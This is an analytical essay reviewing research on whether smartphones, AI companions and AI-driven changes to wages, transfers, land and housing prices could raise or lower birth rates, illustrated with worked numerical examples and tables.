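Smartphones are the best test so far of whether a new technology can reduce births without making children more expensive. The main studies examine whether phones made births fall faster. The American magazine Reason (2026) objects that births were falling long before anyone had a smartphone, which is a good argument against blaming phones for the whole decline but doesn't address whether they accelerated it.

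*Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) relies on a deal that let Americans use an iPhone only with the phone company AT&T from June 2007 to February 2011. AT&T's mobile data network reached only some counties, so the paper compares births in 914 counties where the network covered more than 90 per cent of people with births in 1,399 counties where it covered less than 10 per cent. The high-coverage counties were much more urban. To correct for this, one method gives more weight to low-coverage counties with similar populations and politics, and another to those whose births had followed a similar path before 2008.

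| Age of women | Change in births, matching on population | Change in births, matching on earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% | −2.5% |

On these estimates, the iPhone accounts for 33 to 52 per cent of the fall in American births per woman of childbearing age between 2007 and 2011. Coverage by Verizon and Sprint, rival carriers that could not yet offer the iPhone, had no such effect on births to young women in 2008 and 2009. The result is therefore less likely to reflect only some other feature of places with good mobile coverage.

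These results still warrant caution. The first method gives a few urban counties so much weight that its comparison group has an effective size of only about 77 counties, and three of its six estimates could easily be due to chance. Births to young women in the AT&T counties also began to fall a year too early for phones to explain the start of the decline. Myers and Hooper found no effect among Black women, which is hard to explain if phones reduce births by changing how young people spend their time.

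*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) covers teenagers in 128 countries. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo argue that teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. As phones get cheaper, more teenagers socialise online, which makes meeting in person less rewarding for the rest, until the whole group moves online. Because each person's choice depends on everyone else's, the group would not necessarily return to meeting in person if phones became slightly more expensive again. In England and Wales, conceptions among girls under 18 fell by 1.3 per cent a year before 2007 and by 8.9 per cent a year afterwards. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo found almost no response among women over 25 in the typical country, whereas Myers and Hooper found smaller declines among older American women too.

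Few teenage pregnancies are planned, so a fall in their number is little evidence that parenthood has become less of a priority. It suggests that births also depend on how often young people meet. For the argument about AI, how meeting less often affects lasting relationships matters more than how it affects teenage pregnancies.

A second paper, *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026), argues that digital technology favours many weak ties over the few close ones that lead to marriage and children. Americans aged 25 to 34 spent 16 minutes a day on games and computer leisure in 2003 and 50 in 2024. In the paper's model, 43 per cent of the fall in American fertility would not have happened if phones had stayed as expensive as in 2007. The model was fitted to the same decline, so this estimate is weaker evidence than a comparison between places.

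Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also compared women with different exposure to 4G, using the fact that 4G networks arrived later in rugged terrain. They estimate that full coverage throughout ages 18 to 25, compared with none, reduced the share of women who had ever married by 34 percentage points, which is an enormous effect. Under one statistical test meant for designs like theirs, the estimate is indistinguishable from zero, but in their simulations the test also rejects designs known to be sound. It is more believable that 4G reduced marriage than that it did so by this much.

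A fall in the number of couples would reduce births more in some countries than in others. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo calculate that lower marriage rates account for 70 per cent of the fall in children per adult among Americans aged 25 to 44. But they cite research on Finland in which about three quarters of the decline in first births since 2010 happened among people who already had a partner.

### AI companions and cheap entertainment

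None of these studies measures whether people who use AI companions (chatbots that serve as friends or romantic partners) are less likely to marry or have children. Smartphones are the nearest comparison, though an imperfect one. In the *Wide and Shallow* model, digital technology can replace some of what a partner provides, such as company, stimulation and reassurance, but not practical help, physical closeness, shared risks or the chance to have a child together. An AI companion that talks well at any hour would replace more of the first group than a phone does, because a phone mostly connects its owner to people who may be busy.

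An AI companion could also spread more easily than a social network, because it works just as well when none of the user's friends have one. On the other hand, AI might help shy or isolated people find a partner, though evidence from dating apps offers limited support for this. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite a study of Tinder's arrival at American colleges that found more casual sex but no increase in long-term relationships.

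If priorities are the main cause of low fertility, births could fall in an AI economy even as homes became cheap. Suppose a child costs a couple as much in lost earnings as in direct costs. If AI halved the direct costs, the full price of a child would fall by a quarter, and in the simple model the couple would have a third more children. But if they also put a quarter less weight on children, the gain would disappear.

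This could happen well before land became scarce. In the comfortable first phase that Duvenaud describes, games, travel and artificial company would get cheaper and better. But machines might also take over the careers that many people now put ahead of children, which would remove one of the strongest reasons not to have them. Any estimate of which effect would be larger is a guess, because nobody has observed a rich society in which most adults had no work to do.

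### Norms shaped by prices, and medical limits

Prices and priorities are also hard to separate, because costs in one decade can shape norms in the next. Kearney and Levine cite evidence that workers have fewer children when their co-workers do. Suppose that high rents lead couples to have 0.1 fewer children on average, and that any fall in other people's family size lowers a couple's own by half as much. The first 0.1 leads to a further 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, for a total of 0.2. Half of the decline would look like a change in norms, even though rents had started it. An economist who compared neighbours paying different rents would find only the first half, because neighbours share the same norms.

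The numbers are invented, but if the feedback is strong, AI could reduce births through prices by much more than such comparisons imply. Strong feedback would also mean that evidence of changing norms doesn't necessarily count against the claim that families are being priced out.

Another weakness is that "priorities" can become a label for whatever remains unexplained. A writer for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, considers Kearney and Levine's reading of the evidence fair but their conclusion vague. The explanation is also reached by elimination, so it depends on having considered every serious alternative, and one of these has received little attention in the debate.

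*Declining Birth Rates in the US* (Hotchkiss and Partey, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, uses a national survey to compare women of different generations at the same age. It found a sharp fall in the desire to have children, but only in Gen Z, the youngest generation surveyed. Weaker desire therefore cannot explain why women in the generations between the baby boomers and Gen Z were less likely to have children than those before them. Medical difficulty in having children has risen among all women since the baby boomers. Because the women were compared at the same age, later motherhood alone cannot explain this rise, though doctors may have become better at finding such problems.

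These results suggest that priorities explain less of the decline so far than of the decline that may come next. They don't refute Kearney and Levine, because a woman can want children at 28 and still put her work first until it is too late to have them. Gen Z women will make most of their decisions about children while AI spreads through the economy. If their weaker desire for children lasts, prices could matter more for them than for their mothers, because a smaller rise in rent will dissuade a couple who only mildly want a second child.

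## The case that AI will make children more affordable

If a small rise in rent can deter a couple from having a second child, a fall in costs might persuade them to have one. AI could make families richer, do some of parents' evening chores and make most of what a child needs cheaper. Births could then hold steady or recover even if young adults kept their current priorities.

In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner imagines billions of robots with human-level intelligence doing almost all the work, so that everyone lives like a billionaire. Parenthood might become cheaper and much more fun, and large families could be "the center of life" for people who no longer had jobs. Or people might have so many toys to play with that births would fall even further. Sumner has "absolutely no idea" which would happen. He makes an exception for "exclusive goods like oceanfront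 homes", which would still be scarce. How affordable children became would depend heavily on how many ordinary homes were scarce too.

In *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) asks what life will be like as births fall and fewer people live among billions of AI systems. He expects the relative financial return to being human to rise, because some jobs will still need people, especially those that involve complex physical work, charisma or persuasion. He also expects shrinking populations to lower house prices. Cheaper homes would help couples afford children, provided that machines did not take over the land people left behind. It is less clear that higher pay would help, because in Becker's framework it also raises the earnings that parents give up to care for children.

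### Higher pay and a shrinking share

Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence depends on land and other resources staying scarce. Restrepo (2025) gets a different answer in *We Won't be Missed*, using a model without that scarcity. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

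Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless there is ever more of it. Producing energy and feeding people are likely examples. AI eventually does work of this kind everywhere, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some of the rest, such as hospitality and live performance. If all work is a bottleneck, total output ends up as

Y = A × (Q + H)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is all human work, measured by the computing power it would take to replace it, and *A* is what one unit of computing power produces. A worker whose job would take *c* units earns *A* × *c*. Pay does not fall to zero, because computing power that replaces a worker cannot do something else. But pay also stops rising with the economy, which now grows only because *Q* does.

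Workers' share of income is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*). If *H* is 1 and *Q* grows from 1 to 99, this share falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, even though nobody's pay is cut. Workers can still buy as many ordinary goods as before. But output has grown fiftyfold, and if land prices rose as much, a day's pay would buy a fiftieth as much land.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI, produce what people used to produce, and be better off. Such gains don't go unused in competitive markets, so total pay outside the zone must be at least as high as before.

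But the zone would need fields, buildings and electricity, and the AI economy would compete for them. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if such resources are scarce, but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even without that expansion, the total of wages and land rents would still rise. A family that owns land would benefit, but a young couple who rent could lose pay while their landlord gained more than they lost.

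The proof covers only the total, so some workers can lose. Once AI can do every task that a group of workers can do, their pay may drop suddenly to the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Most couples have perhaps fifteen or twenty years in which to have children, so a decade of low pay during the transition could lower a cohort's completed fertility even if pay later recovered.

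Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) largely agrees with Trammell and Korinek's review that wages could rise or fall, but that labour's share of income will probably approach zero. Births would then depend on the family share, the part of total income that ordinary households receive from wages, capital and transfers together.

### A model of births with AI capital

Few economic models include both AI and the decision to have children. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, provides one, with overlapping generations: young adults who work and have children, and retirees who live on their savings. The young divide their resources between their own consumption, children and retirement. A child costs them only time, a fraction κ of their working hours. If they could earn *w* by working all the time and receive dividends *d* from firms, the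 number of children they choose is

n = (w + d) ÷ (κ × w × (2 + βγ))

Here β is how much they value the future and γ is their chance of surviving into retirement. Wabenga Yango sets κ at about 0.19, which gives two children per household.

In Wabenga Yango's model, firms combine labour, ordinary capital and AI capital, which is a separate input because it can replace workers in some tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do so. It is the percentage change in the ratio of AI capital to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to AI capital. Wabenga Yango sets σ at 2. With hours and ordinary capital held fixed, 10 per cent more AI capital then raises output by 1.4 per cent and wages by 0.35 per cent, so workers earn more but receive a smaller share of output.

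Births rise slightly in this model. Wabenga Yango attributes the rise to higher wages, which make households richer. But the wage appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for births, so a wage increase alone would lower them. Births rise only if dividends grow faster than wages. Dividends do so in this model because firms' profits are a fixed tenth of output, and output grows faster than wages.

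On these figures, 10 per cent more AI capital raises births by only about 0.1 per cent, and even a hundredfold increase would take a household from 2 children to about 2.4. Young adults get little of the new income because the returns on capital go to retirees, who hold the savings. Longer lives reduce births because couples save more for old age. When Wabenga Yango subjects the model to equally large random changes in AI and longevity, longevity accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in births.

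More AI capital lowers wages if σ is above about 3.03, which is 1 divided by ordinary capital's share of income (0.33). Above this threshold, workers lose more pay when machines take over their tasks than they gain from a more productive economy. But a lower wage also reduces the income parents give up to care for children, so it raises births as long as dividends hold up. Wabenga Yango's claim that the effect on births reverses at the same threshold therefore doesn't follow from the formula. As Wabenga Yango describes the simulations, the rise in births shrinks towards zero as σ increases but doesn't clearly reverse.

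Wabenga Yango considers values of σ above 3 implausible, because estimates for labour and capital in general mostly lie between 0.4 and 1.3. But those estimates describe machines that could do only part of what workers do, and σ could be far higher in an AI economy, where machines can do nearly all of it.

The larger limitation is that the model leaves out land, housing and school fees, so its mildly hopeful result does not account for the risk that couples will be priced out of a home.

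### When wages fall

When children have direct costs as well as taking up parents' time, a fall in wages can raise or lower births. Parents give up less pay to care for children, but families also have less to spend. The net effect depends on how much of the lost pay is replaced by transfers.

Suppose a couple could earn 100 if both worked all the time, and they devote half of that to children. Each child costs them 15 in lost earnings and 15 in direct costs, so they have 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.7 children. AI then halves their wages, which cuts the lost earnings to 7.5 per child.

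| Situation | Full income | Full price of a child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before wages fall | 100 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Transfers replace all the lost pay | 100 | 22.5 | 2.2 |
| Transfers replace half of it | 75 | 22.5 | 1.7 |
| No transfers | 50 | 22.5 | 1.1 |
| Transfers replace all of it, but direct costs double | 100 | 37.5 | 1.3 |

With full transfers, the couple have more children than before. Without transfers, they have fewer, although each child costs less. If transfers replace half of what they lost, they have the same number as before. In the last row, transfers are generous but land or schooling is expensive, and the higher prices more than cancel the gain. In this example, direct costs could rise by half before a couple with full transfers had fewer children than at the start. If AI made construction, tutoring or childcare cheaper, births would rise further.

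Direct costs matter more as wages fall. If human work became worthless, parents would lose no earnings by staying at home, and the number of children they had would depend only on how their transfers and other income compared with the price of housing, schooling and other direct costs. At the original direct costs, a couple with transfers of 100 would then have 3.3 children, while a couple with no transfers or other income would have none.

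AI might also reduce the hours that children take. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, cites a survey of 65 AI experts in Japan and Britain, who estimated that within ten years machines could replace 44 per cent of the time people spend on housework, but only 28 per cent of the time they spend on care. If the couple in the example saved 28 per cent of the time each child takes, and their wages did not fall, they would have 1.9 children instead of 1.7. However, employers could claim some of the time saved. Adserà cites research suggesting that workers whose jobs AI complements may work longer hours, partly because AI also monitors their effort.

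Better leisure could also make parents' time more valuable to them, as in Kearney and Levine's account. Forethought argues that people with superb machine-made entertainment might turn down even free human services, because using them takes time. Raising a child takes far more time than attending a concert, so better entertainment could discourage even couples without jobs from having children.

### What people do with a windfall

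The couple in the table spend half of any extra income on children. Lotteries are a good test of how real people behave, because a prize makes them richer without changing their wages.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families?*, compared players in three Swedish lotteries within groups where chance alone decided the size of the prize. Over the next ten years, men had 0.056 more children for every million kronor (about 140,000 dollars) they had won, which was 13.6 per cent more than they would otherwise have had. The effect on women was small and could have been due to chance.

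Marriage explains part of the difference for men. A million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, mainly among men with below-median incomes. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that changes in marriage and divorce account for 20 to 40 per cent of the extra births.

American lottery winners had children sooner but did not end up with more of them. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2025) used tax records on more than 888,000 people who won at least 1,000 dollars between the ages of 25 and 44. It compared the years before and after a win, large prizes with small ones, and current winners with people who would win later. Births rose a little in the year after a win, mostly among people without children, but the difference had disappeared within five years. The estimates rule out an increase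 of more than 0.01 children per 100,000 dollars, whereas the figure for Swedish men is 0.04. The Swedish study followed people for longer, which may explain some of the gap.

In Taiwan, Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025) found that a lottery prize of 5 million Taiwan dollars led to 0.06 more children, mostly because childless winners had a first child. They calculate that 10 per cent more wealth raises births by about 1.5 per cent. If this relationship held at any scale, Americans would need about seven times their current wealth to lift their fertility rate from 1.57 to 2.1. An AI boom might make them that wealthy, but lottery prizes are weak evidence for the effect of such a large change.

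Lottery winners in Taiwan who already had children spent more on them, and some bought homes in neighbourhoods with better schools or paid for education abroad. One winning family can outbid others for such a home, but if AI made every family richer at once, they would bid against each other and the price would rise with their incomes. The effect on marriage might not carry over either. Bulman and colleagues suggest that money makes winners more attractive as partners, but a payment to everyone would give nobody that advantage.

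Births have fallen as countries grew richer, but optimists can cite studies of lottery winners to argue that income from AI could have a different effect. Cesarini and colleagues pooled the strongest of these studies and found that unearned wealth modestly raises births. Much of past growth reached families as higher wages, which increased the pay parents gave up when they took time to care for children. Income from AI could instead arrive as dividends or transfers, which are more like a lottery prize than a pay rise.

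### Losing work to a machine

Many couples might lose a job to AI well before they receive any dividend from it. According to Bulman and colleagues, studies of local labour and housing markets find that births rise in the short run when families' circumstances improve, but most could not establish whether people ended up with larger families. Adserà reviews evidence that unemployment and unstable contracts lower births. Where demand fell for workers in male-dominated industries, mainly manufacturing, marriage and births declined, especially among less educated men. In some disadvantaged groups, a rise in teenage births offset part of the fall, but that is less likely now that teenage births are much rarer.

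Industrial robots are the closest precedent for AI. Adserà cites US research finding that the spread of robots hurt men's job prospects, made them less attractive as husbands and shifted births towards unmarried parents. This shift does not necessarily mean fewer children. But robots replaced particular workers in particular places while most people kept their jobs, so the finding is a poor guide to a society in which nearly everyone is out of work.

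The effect on births also depends on whether men or women lose more work. Daniel Hess, a pronatalist researcher, expects AI to lower births on balance. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, he cites evidence that births tend to rise with men's incomes and fall with women's, and warns that AI could hit men's work harder, as recent changes in manufacturing have. However, Adserà cites an International Monetary Fund finding that women are more likely than men to hold jobs highly exposed to AI, though many of those jobs also stand to gain from it. If women's careers suffered more, births could rise, as in Goldin's model, but families would also have less money.

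Transfers could replace lost income but perhaps not lost security. A lottery winner has the money before having a child, whereas a couple living on transfers need them to continue for some twenty years, under governments not yet elected. If they doubt the transfers will last, they may plan for a budget that supports 1.1 children even while receiving one that supports 2.2.

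## Whether land and housing will outrun family incomes

A couple can rely on transfers only if the payments keep up with the prices of what a family has to buy. Land prices would be the hardest to keep up with, because machines can make more of almost everything else. Whether families could still afford land in an AI economy depends on the shares of total income that go to land and to families.

### Two shares of income

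Dividing both land rent and family income by total output gives

total land rent ÷ total family income = land's share of output ÷ family share

In any economy, families as a group are priced out of housing only if land's share of output rises relative to theirs. If output rises a hundredfold and both shares stay the same, land rents and family incomes also rise a hundredfold, and families are no less able to afford a home.

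Suppose land earns 5 per cent of output and families receive 80 per cent. Renting all the land would then cost about 6 per cent of family income. If families' share of output fell to 10 per cent and land's share stayed at 5, renting all the land would cost 50 per cent of family income. If residential land earns half of all land rent, the cost of renting it would rise from about 3 to 25 per cent of family income, excluding the cost of buildings.

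Family income here includes any land rent that families receive. If families own half of all land, total land rent can never be more than twice their income, however scarce land becomes. This limit protects families only as a group, because most couples deciding whether to have children are too young to have inherited much and so are more likely to pay rent than to collect it.

### What happens to land's share

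The formula that Korinek used for people and machines keeps land's share fixed. A more general one lets it change. Let *T* be land and *N* everything that works alongside it, such as people, machines and buildings. Then

Y = (a × N^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × T^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else, so a high σ means that producers can easily manage with less land. Korinek's formula is the special case where σ equals 1.

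If land, like labour, earns what one more unit of it would add to output, then

price of land ÷ price of other inputs = ((1−a) ÷ a) × (N ÷ T)^(1/σ)

Multiplying both sides by *T* ÷ *N* turns prices into incomes:

land's share ÷ share of everything else = ((1−a) ÷ a) × (N ÷ T)^((1−σ)/σ)

Suppose *N* doubles while the amount of land stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the price of land relative to other inputs quadruples. The quantity of land relative to those inputs has halved, so income from land doubles relative to income from them. If σ is 2, the relative price of land rises by only about 40 per cent, and its relative income falls by about 30 per cent. As *N* keeps growing, land's share of income tends to one if σ is below 1 and to zero if σ is above 1.

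The table shows what happens to a land share that starts at 5 per cent.

| σ | Other inputs grow 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 14% | 23% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.25 | 3.2% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Land rents can rise steeply even as land's share of income falls. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs, is 1.25 and other inputs grow a thousandfold, output rises about 830-fold and the rent on a given site about 215-fold. A worker whose pay still bought the same amount of ordinary goods, as in Restrepo's model, could rent only 1/215 as much land as before. Land's share of income would fall to about a quarter of its starting level, so families could still rent as much land as before if their own share fell by no more than that, for example from 80 to 21 per cent.

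### Evidence on how scarce land will be

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5 per cent. The share was much higher in the distant past and shows few signs of recovering. They add that the share is much higher if it includes urban land, which is valuable mostly because it is near other people.

This history suggests that σ is above 1 but doesn't prove it. Fertiliser and better seeds raised the yield per acre, which has the same effect as adding land, so land's share could have fallen even if other inputs were poor substitutes for it.

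Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation*, cite more direct estimates from construction. These put σ at 1.16 for homes and 1.39 for commercial property in the county that includes Pittsburgh, and at about 1.25 in Chicago and Berlin. Builders there could respond to expensive land by adding floors.

An AI economy might not be able to build upwards for everything it needs. A data centre can have many storeys, but a solar panel shades any panel below it. If growth eventually depended on collecting more sunlight, σ could drop below 1 even though it is above 1 for offices and flats. Trammell and Patel likewise think the share of natural resources may stay low for a long time but will presumably rise to 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. That would be the late scarcity that Duvenaud fears.

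### Why land prices can outgrow rents

Hirano and Toda try to explain why land still matters so much to households even though farming and other land-intensive industries have shrunk. Real estate makes up more than half of household wealth in 27 of the 29 OECD countries they compare.

In their model, young workers save a fixed fraction of their wages for old age by buying land from retired people, so the price of land rises in step with wages. Rents depend on what land adds to production, and they rise more slowly than wages if σ is above 1 and technology improves faster elsewhere than in the use of land. If σ is 1.25, wages grow by 2 per cent a year and land gets no more productive, rents grow by about 1.6 per cent a year. After a century, the price of land is seven times as high and rents are five times as high.

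Hirano and Toda prove that under these conditions land must cost more than all its future rents are worth today. Buyers pay the extra because they expect to sell to the next generation. Buying a home can therefore get harder relative to renting, even as land becomes less important to production.

The young in this model are never priced out, because land prices and wages rise together. If wages fell and workers were still the only buyers, land prices would fall too. But AI could break that link if the owners of AI companies also stored their wealth in land, because prices would then follow the owners' incomes. The owners might prefer shares or gold, though, and Hirano and Toda acknowledge that the model can't predict which asset will be overvalued when savers can choose between several.

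Hirano and Toda also defend the assumption that σ is above 1 by pointing out that a lower value would eventually make interest rates infinite. This defence is weaker for an AI economy. Interest rates rise without limit in the model because only wage earners buy land, so its price falls further and further behind its rent. Richer buyers would bid up the price and so lower the return.

### How scarce resources affect wages

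Scarce land can also hurt families by reducing their pay. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines take over easier tasks first. Wages can rise forever if people keep enough of the hard tasks. But when the model includes a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land, wages always eventually fall to what a machine earns.

Each extra machine has less of the scarce resource to work with, so at some point building more machines stops being profitable. Automation continues, however, and the existing machines spread over more tasks until people are no longer scarce compared with them. In one simulation, the scarce resource receives 10 per cent of income and machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each year. Wages peak after about 10 years, and workers lose their scarcity value after 25. The resource's share is still 10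 per cent at the end, so families lose ground only because their own share falls.

Faster invention could offset this. In another version of the model, machines also do research, and wages rise sharply along with output. Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to eventually hold back research too, but they don't combine the two effects.

They also distinguish temporary from lasting scarcity. Computer chips may be in short supply for years, but companies can build more chip factories, while land, minerals and sunlight stay scarce. Which of these runs short matters to families, because a shortage of rare minerals would slow the machine economy without taking land from housing.

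### Who will receive what machines earn

Trammell and Patel expect the family share to depend almost entirely on who owns capital. They expect capital owners' share of income, historically 20 to 40 per cent in rich countries, to approach 100 per cent once machines can do all work.

In the United States, the wealthiest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent. If all income went to shareholders in those proportions, the other 90 per cent of households would receive 7 per cent of it, close to the 10 per cent in the earlier example. This excludes any payments governments might make to families from taxes on land or AI profits.

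Most households with substantial assets own a home. Trammell and Patel call a cheap house "almost uniquely ill-suited" to benefiting from automation, because it doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy. They expect the very rich to bid for beautiful beaches but not for family houses around Kansas City. That would hurt homeowners who hope to live off their property but help couples who want to buy an ordinary house.

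The timing of income could affect births as much as the total. When people can no longer save out of wages, they get most of their wealth through inheritance. Trammell and Patel warn that people might be far richer in the last two or three decades of life than at any time before, unless parents pass on wealth much sooner. A couple who can't afford a second child at 32 could be very rich by 65.

In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and Alex Imas, who heads research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, disagreed about how far the family share will fall. Imas thinks human work may stay valuable wherever customers care that a person does it. He described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had.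 When there were 500 copies, bids fell sharply for the human-made print but did not change for the AI-made one.

Trammell expects spending on such work to remain a tiny part of the economy. He imagined a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that people with enough horses, yoghurt and tents would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell and Imas both said the question was open, and Imas stressed that economists lack the data to settle it.

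If Imas is right, families would keep more of their wages, but city land would probably stay expensive because people who sell care, teaching or companionship usually have to live near their customers.

In the same discussion, Trammell argued that relying on shares is a problem because people who never tire of accumulating wealth will end up with most of it. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, and families spend half of what they earn while the keenest investors spend almost nothing. The families' wealth grows by 10 per cent a year but halves every eight years relative to the investors' wealth. Raising a child is expensive, so parents would tend to fall behind people without children.

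Trammell was less worried about whether ordinary people could buy into AI at all. He pointed out that private companies make up well under a fifth of the total value of American firms above a very small size, and he thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. Imas added that AI might be like electricity, which enriched its users more than its suppliers, especially if freely available models stay only months behind the best.

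### Buildings, permits and distance

Families need homes, and land is only part of a home's cost. According to Trammell and Patel, the median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the price therefore pays for the building or for a location near other people.

Robots could make the building much cheaper. Suppose a home costs a family 100 a year, 60 for the building and 40 for the site. If robots cut the cost of the building by three quarters, the total falls to 55. The site rent would then have to more than double relative to the family's income for the home to cost as much as before.

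Whether families would get this benefit depends on planning rules. Where officials limit the number of homes, the same buyers compete for the same homes even when construction gets cheaper, so prices stay high and the savings go to whoever owns land with permission to build. Height limits also stop builders from adding floors instead of using more land, which makes σ in those places much lower than it could be.

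Rents fall where builders can respond to demand. Apartment List's *National Rent Report* attributes several years of weak rents in the United States to a wave of new apartment buildings. Its national median rent fell by 0.8 per cent in 2023, 0.5 per cent in 2024 and 1.2 per cent in 2025. By November 2026 the wave was nearly over, and rents were 0.5 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Cheap transport would increase the number of usable sites. If people could sleep or work in self-driving cars and were willing to live twice as far from a city centre, the area within reach would be four times as large. If most adults had no job to travel to, they could live almost anywhere with power and a good internet connection. Many parents would still want to be near grandparents, friends and a good school, so remote land is only a partial substitute for land where people already live.

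### San Francisco's boom

San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, is the clearest recent example of AI money pushing up housing costs. Apartment rents there rose by 12.9 per cent in the year to November 2026, compared with 1.6 per cent nationally, according to CoStar Group's *Apartments.com Releases Multifamily Rent Growth Report for November 2026* (2026). In San Antonio, where builders had added more homes than renters wanted, rents fell by 1.8 per cent.

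Other measures vary widely. Wang's *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市* (2026) reports that the rent of one-bedroom flats in the city rose 26 per cent, to 4,410 dollars a month. Carbonaro's *US rents rise for first time in more than three years* (2026) reports that asking rents in the whole metropolitan area rose only 6.3 per cent in the year to October. That was still the biggest increase among the 50 largest metropolitan areas, 26 of which had falling rents.

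Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* cites figures from the estate agency Compass showing that the city's median house sale price was also 25 per cent higher than a year earlier. Many of the buyers are AI executives with young children. One couple who work in healthcare settled for a one-bedroom flat after others bid up the rent on a home they wanted.

This is pricing out on a small scale. Some people's incomes rise much faster than others' while the number of homes hardly changes, so the people who fall behind get less space or leave. But this is weak evidence about an AI economy, for several reasons.

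The people outbidding nurses in San Francisco are mostly well-paid workers and investors who want to live near the AI companies. In an AI economy, machines would do most of those workers' jobs, and the machines' owners would have less reason to crowd into one city. People who move to San Francisco also leave homes behind elsewhere, so part of the increase in demand there is offset by a decrease in other places.

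The city was also unusual before the boom because it had been short of housing for decades and prices were recovering from a slump after the pandemic. *San Francisco Rents Spike 22% in a Year* (Maglione, 2026) reports that the metropolitan area had added only 10,000 to 15,000 jobs in a year, and that the city's chief economist thought a lack of new homes could explain why such modest growth had caused a spike. The same money might have raised housing costs much less in a city that built more.

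### What data centres do to land and power prices

Data centres are a better test because their land and electricity go to machines. So far, few places have them. Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing?* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of American counties have none and two counties in northern Virginia have about 19 per cent of the country's mapped total.

Land close to them can become extremely expensive. *Big Tech Is Buying Up America's Land*, a reposted press article, reports that an acre of rural land that used to cost tens of thousands of dollars can sometimes fetch more than 3 million. At 3 million dollars an acre and eight homes to the acre, a builder would spend 375,000 dollars per home on land alone. Montana pasture costs about 920 dollars an acre, and the gap suggests that companies are paying more for access to power and networks, which they can extend, than for the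 ground itself.

Studies disagree about how data centres affect house prices, partly because they compare different areas. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, use places' pre-existing features to predict where data centres would grow. They find lasting increases in local house prices, but also in jobs and the number of businesses. Homes may cost more there partly because more people have work.

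Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, finds that the average price difference between homes within 1.5 miles of a new data centre in Virginia or Texas and homes 5 to 10 miles away is close to zero. This doesn't contradict the other result, because a data centre that raised prices across a whole county would affect both groups of homes. Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reports higher prices closer to the sites in Virginia, but this is a correlation, and companies may have chosen areas that were already expensive.

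*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centres slightly lowered American electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. A 10 per cent increase in a state's data-centre capacity reduced the household price by about 0.4 per cent. Much of a power bill covers fixed costs such as power lines, and a big new customer helps to pay for them.

To separate cause from coincidence, Watten and colleagues used the length of motorway that planners had drawn through each state in 1947, which helps to predict where data centres were built. It is a fairly weak predictor, but the result holds up under a statistical test designed for weak predictors. They warn that the effect could reverse if power companies can't build fast enough.

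Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) expect such a reversal in Texas. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, they modelled 371 announced data-centre projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, household electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, mostly because power stations can charge more for their electricity. New gas plants near the data centres would cut the increase to 0.92 cents. For a family using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, the main case adds about 200 dollars a year, which is unlikely to decide whether they have another child.

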